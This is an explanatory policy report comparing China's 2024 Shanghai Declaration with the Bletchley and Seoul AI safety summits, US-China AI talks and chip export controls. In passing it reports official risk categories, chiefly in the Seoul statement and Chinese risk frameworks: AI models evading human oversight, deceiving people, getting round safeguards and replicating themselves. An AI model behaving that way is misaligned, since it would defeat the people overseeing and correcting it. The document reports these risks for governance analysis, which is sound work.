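# China's 2024 Shanghai Declaration on AI Compared with the Bletchley and Seoul Summits

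## What were the Bletchley, Seoul and Shanghai meetings, and what did China agree to?

The Chinese hosts of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, a statement of principles, when the conference opened on 4 July 2024. A different set of governments had been working on the same subject since November 2023, when Britain held the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024. This series, the summit track, concentrated on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

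China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States and the European Union. Six months later it attended the ministers' session in Seoul, but it is not listed in the resulting statement. It also opened direct talks on AI with the United States in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit.

| Date | Text | Governments listed | China's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
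| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China alone | Author |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | 10 countries and the EU | Not listed |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Not at the session |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, not listed |
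| 4 July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | No known signatories | Host |

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in his keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The full English text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), consists of suggestions to other countries and contains no commitments with dates or numbers.

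Its central claim is that all states, whatever their size or political system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". On that basis, China calls for sharing AI under open-source terms and opposes technological monopolies, "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text does not name the United States, but the target is fairly plain. Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, the day before Xi spoke. Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, traces the complaint back to a July 2023 speech at the UN Security Council in which China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs".

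The Initiative is closer to Western positions on safety. Under it, developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and governments should set up testing and assessment according to levels of risk. Huang points out that Britain, the United States and the EU had all proposed something similar. The Initiative also has a strong passage on sovereignty, which would have AI suppliers obey the laws of every country they sell to and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs.

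Finally, on institutions, China wants developing countries to have more say. It supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an international body to govern AI, which is much weaker than proposing one. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called the Initiative the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance, but said it was unclear what sort of institution Beijing had in mind.

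### Bletchley Park, 1-2 November 2023

Britain convened the Bletchley summit alone and chose the guests. About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The invitation to China caused a row in London. The Independent reported that Britain's relations with China were already poor after a series of security disputes, including the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Liz Truss, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that other critics came from his own party. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, reported that opponents likened the policy to appeasement.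 Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November and shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. His speech largely summarized the Initiative. He called for stronger management of technological risks, human control over AI and a larger voice for developing countries, and said that China was willing "to enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides", according to Concordia AI. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, highlighted two sharper passages, in which Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence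 technology". Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interpreted the second as an allusion to the American chip restrictions. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the delegation promoted the Initiative at the summit and planned bilateral talks with other countries there.

The countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the same day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of 28 countries, including China, and the EU. Press reports describe the countries as "signing" the declaration, but the list is headed "The countries represented were", and the text contains resolutions and affirmations but no legal obligations. China's assent is not in doubt, however, and Sunak said afterwards that China had signed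 the same communiqué as everyone else.

It is less clear whether China took part on the second day. On 2 November Sunak announced that "like-minded" governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release, and Reuters reported that China's representatives had no part in that day's talks. The next day the Chinese science ministry contradicted this, telling Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on 2 November (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*, 2023).

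Both accounts could be right. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows two parallel meetings that day. Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, brought her "international counterparts" back together to agree on next steps. The National (2023) listed the guests at Sunak's opening session as the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. A vice-minister of science would fit much better in Donelan's meeting than in Sunak's, so Wu most likely spent the day with the ministers and was absent when the leaders discussed testing. This is an inference, and Reuters understood the Chinese ministry to be referring to the senior meeting. The British government refused to comment on which countries attended which meeting.

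The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome of the testing session. It lists ten countries and the EU, plus ten companies, none of them Chinese, although Alibaba and Tencent had people at the summit. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, came close to saying that Britain had kept China out on purpose when he told Bloomberg TV the day before that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also mentioned protocol as a possible reason, since Wu ranked below the other participants. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. Nothing public shows whether Britain offered China the text.

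### Seoul, 21-22 May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together, with separate sessions for leaders and ministers. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video on 21 May, for what the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) calls "a limited number of participants". The two countries' technology ministers chaired a larger session in Seoul on 22 May. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' session, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

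Each session of the Seoul summit produced its own text, though accounts often treat the two as one. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both. Leaders representing Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annexed statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. The same governments are on the Bletchley safety-testing list. So the small group that met without China on the second day at Bletchley had become the upper tier of the summit, and its annex refers to the testing statement as its starting point.

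The Seoul Ministerial Statement opens with a list of 27 countries and the EU, which does not include China. Some accounts wrongly say that China signed it. For example, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024) says Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements". *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), a same-day report from the regulatory news service MLex, correctly says that China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements. The confusion may come from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary company promises made at the summit, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI did join.

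China was one of only three of the 28 countries on the Bletchley list that were missing from the Seoul ministerial list, along with Brazil and Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand were new, which brought the Seoul total to 27. (New Zealand also joined the Bletchley Declaration, but only in October 2024.) The official programme had announced representatives from 30 countries for the ministers' session, which matches the original 28 plus Mexico and New Zealand. It looks as though the hosts expected all 30 and three did not put their names to the result, but the programme does not list the countries, so it cannot confirm this.

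A country missing from the list of adopters did not necessarily object to the Statement. Ireland, an EU member, had no obvious quarrel with a text that the EU adopted. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024) lists 19 governments as the main participants in the session. China is among them, and is the only one of the 19 that did not adopt the Statement. Brazil and Ireland are not listed, but they may still have attended, since the list also omits nine countries that adopted the text.

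### Why China's name is missing from the Seoul statement

Beijing does not appear to have given a reason in public, and neither MLex nor the Japanese ministry offered one. The available explanations are inferences, many of them carried over from the argument about the second day at Bletchley.

One explanation is that the summits conflicted with China's stated policy. In October 2023 China had said that it opposed exclusive groups and wanted AI institutions to grow out of the UN, whereas the two summit hosts chose which states to invite. China's behaviour at the UN fits this explanation. In March 2024, two months before Seoul, it co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in the General Assembly, so it had no general objection to endorsing a text alongside the United States. But the policy does not explain why China agreed to the Bletchley declaration, since China had stated it two weeks earlier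 and Britain had chosen the guests there too.

Another explanation is that the summits themselves had changed. China accepted the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, before the smaller group had produced anything. By the Seoul ministerial meeting, that group had twice adopted texts without China and was setting up a network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. The Ministerial Statement gives those institutes a central role. China had no national institute in 2024, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes, although the Shanghai and Beijing city governments founded comparable bodies later that year. The Statement also allows for "other relevant institutions", so the lack of a national institute was not a formal obstacle. But signing would have meant endorsing a programme whose main decisions were made in a session closed to China.

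The wording may also have mattered. The Ministerial Statement goes into more detail than the Bletchley Declaration about what governments should do with dangerous models, and China's delegation could have lacked the authority or the wish to accept it. Reuters reported after Bletchley a suggestion that Britain wanted a united front, but this is a less convincing explanation for Seoul, because the hosts had invited China to the session that adopted the text.

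The change in the summit track seems the most persuasive of these explanations, mainly because it accounts for the difference between November and May, but it is still a guess. The South Korean president's office did not treat the episode as a break. It presented China's attendance as opening the way for Chinese leaders to join later summits, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

### Shanghai, 4-7 July 2024

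WAIC is a yearly conference and trade show, and local technology companies used the 2024 edition to display their latest language models. That year the organisers also billed it as a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening ceremony. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and the city's most senior official, announced the Shanghai Declaration at the same ceremony, according to Concordia AI (2024). TechNode, citing the party newspaper *People's Daily*, also reports that Chen released it, while Concordia AI's review of the year says the conference published it. These accounts are compatible, but none identifies who drafted the text or lists a foreign government as a co-author.

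There is no sign that any state other than China signed or endorsed the Shanghai Declaration. Part of the evidence is that Concordia AI's two accounts of Shanghai mention no signatories. This omission carries some weight because, when Concordia AI wrote about Bletchley, it gave the number of signatories and said China was one of them.

More than 30 countries attended a ministerial roundtable that China held during the conference. The discussion included "bottom lines" for AI safety, meaning limits that developers should not cross. Concordia AI reports little else about the roundtable and does not list the countries, name the ministers or mention a joint statement. The attendance figure is not comparable with the 28 at Bletchley and the 27 at Seoul, because those count governments that accepted a text, not just those that came to a meeting.

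Officials negotiate a joint text by circulating drafts, and any government that wants its name on the result can hold out against a phrase it dislikes. The final text tends to be vague, but all the governments listed have accepted every line, and others can quote it back to them. A host can write whatever it wants in its own declaration because no other government has to agree, and guests are not asked to sign or reject it.

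The UK government also issued its summary of Bletchley in its own name, as "a statement by the United Kingdom" in its capacity as chair. It could therefore report ideas that had no general support, such as a rule that developers must prove a model safe before they deploy it. Attending Bletchley did not commit China to that idea, just as a minister's attendance at the Shanghai roundtable did not commit that minister's country to the Shanghai Declaration. The British summary was meant to report what participants had discussed, while the Shanghai Declaration reads more like a restatement of policy that China had already settled. Its call for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", as quoted by TechNode, repeats word for word a phrase from the Initiative of the previous October.

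## How do the declarations differ on risk, and what did each set in motion?

The governments at Bletchley and Seoul worried most about what the newest models might be able to do. The Shanghai Declaration treats AI as a single technology, with no separate category for those models. It puts AI's development first and lists harms that people could already cause with it. The table compares the full texts, which come from the UK government, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024).

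| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Shanghai Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks named | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; bias | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight; autonomous replication | Breaches of data security and privacy; disinformation; hacking; terrorist and criminal use |
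| Who must act | Everyone, but above all the developers of frontier AI | Governments, with risk frameworks and outside evaluation; developers | Governments, with laws and testing; industry, with self-discipline |
| Rights and values | Human rights, fairness, privacy | Human rights, privacy, cultural and linguistic diversity | Equal rights of states to AI; national laws and traditions; privacy |
| Institutions preferred | Existing forums, further summits, a scientific network | AI safety institutes and similar bodies | A global mechanism, with the UN as main channel |
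| Next steps | Shared evidence on risks; a new meeting in 2024 | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit | No dates or tasks |

### Three accounts of risk

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The risks they cited included misuse and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might pursue something its makers did not want. They were concerned because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, which makes them hard to predict. The declaration gives no example of a catastrophe, and a regulator could not have built a test from its wording.

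The Seoul ministers described risks in more testable terms. They agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They also named a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means copying and changing itself without human permission. Because they included propensity, testers would have to find out what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

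The Shanghai Declaration has seven paragraphs on development, followed by five on safety. The safety part opens with the importance of AI safety, "especially to data security and privacy protection". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which may partly explain this emphasis. The declaration then turns to harms committed by people: the manipulation of public opinion, disinformation, hacking, and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It comes closest to the Bletchley concern about control when it calls for "human decision-making and supervision" and for AI that is controllable. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

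There is a similar gap over rights. The phrase "human rights" occurs in both summit texts and nowhere in the Shanghai Declaration, where the main holders of rights are countries. (The smaller group of leaders in Seoul also promised to protect "democratic values", but that phrase is absent from the ministers' statement, which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates adopted.)

The three declarations overlap more than the table suggests. All three leave regulation to each country. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "national circumstances" and the Shanghai Declaration to "national conditions". All three also favour testing and more help for developing countries, and none is binding. A government could accept all three positions on risk without contradicting itself. China had already accepted the Bletchley wording on catastrophic harm, and nothing in the Shanghai Declaration retracts that.

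### Was one side for safety and the other for development?

The Bletchley and Seoul summits dealt with innovation and development as well as safety, so the contrast with Shanghai is not simply safety versus development. The Bletchley Declaration starts with the opportunities of AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also favours "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and policies to help developing countries build up their own AI capacity and "address the development gap". In Seoul, the ministers gave innovation and inclusivity a section each, alongside the one on safety.

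Speeches at WAIC itself cast doubt on the second half. On 5 July 2024, the day after the Declaration came out, Concordia AI held a forum there on frontier AI safety. Zhuang Mudi, a senior Shanghai city official, opened it by citing the Bletchley Declaration alongside China's own Initiative. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the tech company Baidu, spoke about loss of control and existential risk, and called for 10% of AI research and development to go to safety and for clear red lines on what developers may build. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about AI that replicates and improves itself, which is close to what the ministers had written in Seoul six weeks earlier. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should advance as fast as capability.

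Concordia AI chose the speakers, so the forum is better evidence of senior Chinese scientists' views than of the government's. Not everyone there agreed, and the law professor Zhang Linghan took a position much closer to the Declaration's. She called China a "leading follower" whose rules need to foster the technology, and she separated immediate risks from uncertain future ones.

The simple contrast therefore fairly describes what the official texts emphasise, but not what people on each side were worried about. By mid-2024 the summit governments had written the risks of frontier AI into a joint text. Prominent scientists in China were discussing the same risks in public, but the Declaration did not include their concerns.

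### The plan for severe-risk thresholds

The ministers at Seoul planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks become severe without added safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the plan as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

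They do not appear to have done it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* judged that the Paris summit had failed to produce concrete safety protocols. The summit's final statement, which China signed but the United States and Britain did not, was mainly about developing AI. Later in 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state were still asking the UN to set binding thresholds, according to DigiChina.

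In the meantime, companies and individual governments have made the decision themselves. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This is one of the Seoul risks, but each company judged for itself when that risk had arrived. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Because that process is secret and run by one country, it is far from a shared international threshold.

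### The network of institutes

The Seoul leaders' plan for a network of AI safety institutes was more successful, and the network started work in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All but Kenya were in the leaders' group at Seoul, which also included Germany and Italy. China is not a member of the network.

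The members have since dropped the word "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. It is a result of the ministers' 2024 plan to collaborate on testing guidelines, but it does not specify which results should stop a model's release.

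China now has a body that might have joined, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 and described it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures later attended Bletchley, which helped make the subject respectable in China, and the new British and American institutes gave well-connected Chinese experts examples to imitate.

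CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues found that it was not set up to test models itself, although some of its members do. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025. An official of China's economic planning agency had said publicly in July that the founders had the government's support, but AI Frontiers still found the relationship ambiguous.

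There is no public evidence that CnAISDA applied to join the network or that the members turned it away. CnAISDA has no testing role, so it would fit awkwardly in a group devoted to measurement. Politics would also make joining harder, since in March 2025 the United States put one of CnAISDA's founding members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. AI Frontiers points out that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact but is likely to discourage it.

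Some contact continues anyway. In July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on testing and standards at WAIC. The more than 70 participants included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, which all belong to the network, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

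### The International AI Safety Report

China has a firmer place in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented the interim findings at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai in 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list China among the nominators, but not the United States. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, are senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is in the writing group.

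This commits Beijing to little. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. That may be why China could stay in. The report may still have had some effect. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a July 2026 policy dialogue saw views on AI risk converging across international forums and partly credited this report and a similar one from the UN.

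### Company promises and compliance

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Zhipu AI was the only Chinese one. Each voluntarily committed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit, explaining how it would look for dangerous capabilities and what it would do if it found them. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later.

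None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Twelve of the 17 signatories from other countries had. IBM and Samsung had published something less than a full framework, while Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates had not published one.

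Zhipu, which now also goes by Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies, and they gave Zhipu a D-. They found it more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some work on handling incidents, but described its leaving extreme risks to government guidance as "complete passivity". Concordia AI has since reported that Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in September 2026, which is a precaution but not the document it promised.

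The Chinese record on publication is clearly worse, but it is less clear how much that matters, because the published frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and found their promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. It gave failing grades to three companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

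On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed a domestic set of promises, the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments. The alliance is a trade body close to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The companies agreed to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about what their systems can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted how similar the language was to Seoul's, for example on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to Concordia AI, the main difference is that the Seoul signatories put more weight on thresholds. A Chinese company can therefore keep its domestic promises without deciding what would make a model too dangerous to release.

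CAICT then asked the companies for details of their safety teams and tests by March 2025. The result was a public list of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found too generic to show what any one company does. A revised version of the commitments appeared at WAIC in July 2025. It adds a promise to take part in international dialogue and more on the abuse of AI in high-risk settings, but does not define the "frontier" risks it mentions. Concordia AI counted 22 signatories, the original 17 plus five. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, so the 22 may include companies that signed only the first version.

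In July 2025 CAICT published test results for 15 Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But it anonymises most of its results, so they are of little use for checking whether a particular company has kept its promises. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT had added frontier risks to its tests by February 2026.

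### Frontier risk enters Chinese documents

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines that a model must not cross and warning signs that come before them. The risks it covers include biological and chemical weapons, deception of humans and self-replication, and among them are all the severe risks that the Seoul ministers named. The Shanghai Declaration, issued a year earlier, mentioned none of those.

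The lab also ran the tests. Its first report covered 18 Chinese and foreign models, and the researchers used evaluation software from Britain's AI institute, according to AI Frontiers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February. The framework is a guideline that the lab cannot make developers follow.

Official language has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), its guidance on AI risks. Preventing loss of control is now one of the framework's five principles. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. Asked the next day about American calls to slow AI development, a foreign ministry spokesman also spoke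 of safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Xi had used similar language at WAIC in July, his first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically.

In a DigiChina commentary, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the change to China's technical progress. She argues that model safety seemed a distant problem to Chinese officials while China's models lagged, and matters more now that they are near the frontier. This would also help explain why the 2024 Declaration has no frontier category. Arcesati is more cautious and doubts the speech shows that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' concerns about alignment. The order of priorities is the same as in 2024, and the new framework still describes promoting AI innovation as the first task.

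## What did the Geneva talks achieve, and how did chip export controls affect them?

The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 were the first between the American and Chinese governments devoted to AI. The two sides exchanged views but issued no joint statement, agreed on no joint work and set no date for a second round. They did not hold official talks on AI again until September 2026. China complained throughout about American limits on selling it advanced chips, but those limits explain the delay between talks less well than one might expect.

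### From California to Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. The talks took six months to arrange. US officials kept expectations low, and Reuters reported beforehand that they did not consider US technology restrictions negotiable.

Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council led the American side. The blog Geopolitechs published the Chinese readout (a government's own summary of a closed meeting) in Chinese and English, and it also lists the departments present. China sent officials from its science, industry and planning ministries, its internet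 regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The US Commerce Department, which writes the chip export controls, also attended. The readout lists no defence ministry from either country.

A National Security Council spokesperson gave the American account the next day, according to Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
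| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subjects | AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and each side's other concerns |
| Complaint | "The misuse of AI" by China and others | American "restrictions and pressure" on China's AI |
| Global rules | Wider consensus on safe and trustworthy AI | The UN as main channel, with widely accepted standards |
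| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. Washington did not publicly specify which misuse of AI it meant. According to the Chinese readout, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks, a point too general to have required talks. "Main channel" is China's usual phrase for the leading role it wants the UN to have. Geopolitechs judged that the talks produced very limited consensus and no material outcome, and nothing published since contradicts that.

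### What the chip rules restricted

The US Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set limits on both processing speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. The second limit matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them.

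Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, then made versions for China that kept most of the processing power but exchanged data more slowly, which brought them under the limit. To restrict these chips too, the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test on 17 October 2023 and instead measured total processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. It also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, and for sales to more than 40 other countries, to stop chips reaching China through them.

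Xi announced the Initiative the next day. A policy statement takes more than a day to draft, so the Initiative was more likely a response to the 2022 rules and to the further tightening that Beijing could foresee. Most of the new rules took effect on 17 November, two days after Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI.

The US Commerce Department justified the controls on military and security grounds, arguing that advanced chips could help China design weapons, speed up military decisions, build autonomous systems and carry out surveillance that violates human rights. The same chip can train a translation model or run a weapons simulation, and an exporter cannot reliably know how it will be used after delivery. The controls therefore restrict chips based on their capabilities, regardless of the buyer.

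A Chinese university or hospital faces the same restriction as an arms laboratory, so Beijing argues that the United States is using security as a pretext to hold back China's whole economy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave this argument some support in September 2022 when he said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Washington's worry about military use is reasonable, but most of the users who lose access are civilians, and each government tends to talk about only one of these points.

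### The chip dispute in the governance texts

Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul declaration mentions chips or export controls. Only the Chinese texts refer to the dispute, and only in general terms. The Initiative is the sharpest, attacking monopolies and coercive measures. Nine months later, the Shanghai Declaration asked countries only to "avoid technical barriers", in a passage about sharing research and infrastructure.

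Premier Li Qiang was a little more specific in his speech at the opening of the 2024 WAIC, where he proposed cooperating more on innovation, spreading the benefits of AI to countries that are behind, and governing the technology jointly so that it serves good ends. As part of the first proposal, he called for cross-border data flows, free trade in equipment and connected infrastructure. American rules restrict that trade, but Li presented free trade as a general principle and did not accuse anyone. At the 2025 conference, he named the short supply of chips as an obstacle to AI's development.

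The language of 2024 may have been softer because of the audience. Beijing was trying to attract ministers and companies from dozens of countries, many of which buy American technology and would not have wanted to take sides. China had protested in Geneva only seven weeks before, so the softer language does not show that it had dropped the complaint.

### The gap after Geneva

The two sides discussed a second round when Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, but did not hold one before Biden left office in January 2025.

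The two governments did reach one agreement in that time. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed to develop military AI prudently. Both governments' published accounts included the nuclear point. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do so less than two weeks before Geneva.

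The understanding is narrow. It includes no means of verification, does not define human control, and leaves both countries free to use AI for early warning or to advise commanders. Neither had announced a plan to hand nuclear launches to a machine, so the promise required little change from them. Still, the two presidents reached a joint position on the most dangerous military use of AI while the chip controls were in force. Washington tightened those controls again on 2 December, 16 days later.

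Donald Trump then spent much of 2025 in a trade war with China, and his administration held no AI dialogue with Beijing that year.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how useful the summit's new channels would be. By July the talks were planned for September, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first on AI under Trump.

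The 2026 AI talks took place in New York on 20 September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on the AI part. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led on both AI and trade, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which quotes China's commerce ministry. The ministry called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so the Geneva talks remain the first of any kind. The officials who negotiate tariffs are now also responsible for AI safety. They have more authority than the Geneva delegates had, but a trade dispute could more easily interrupt their work.

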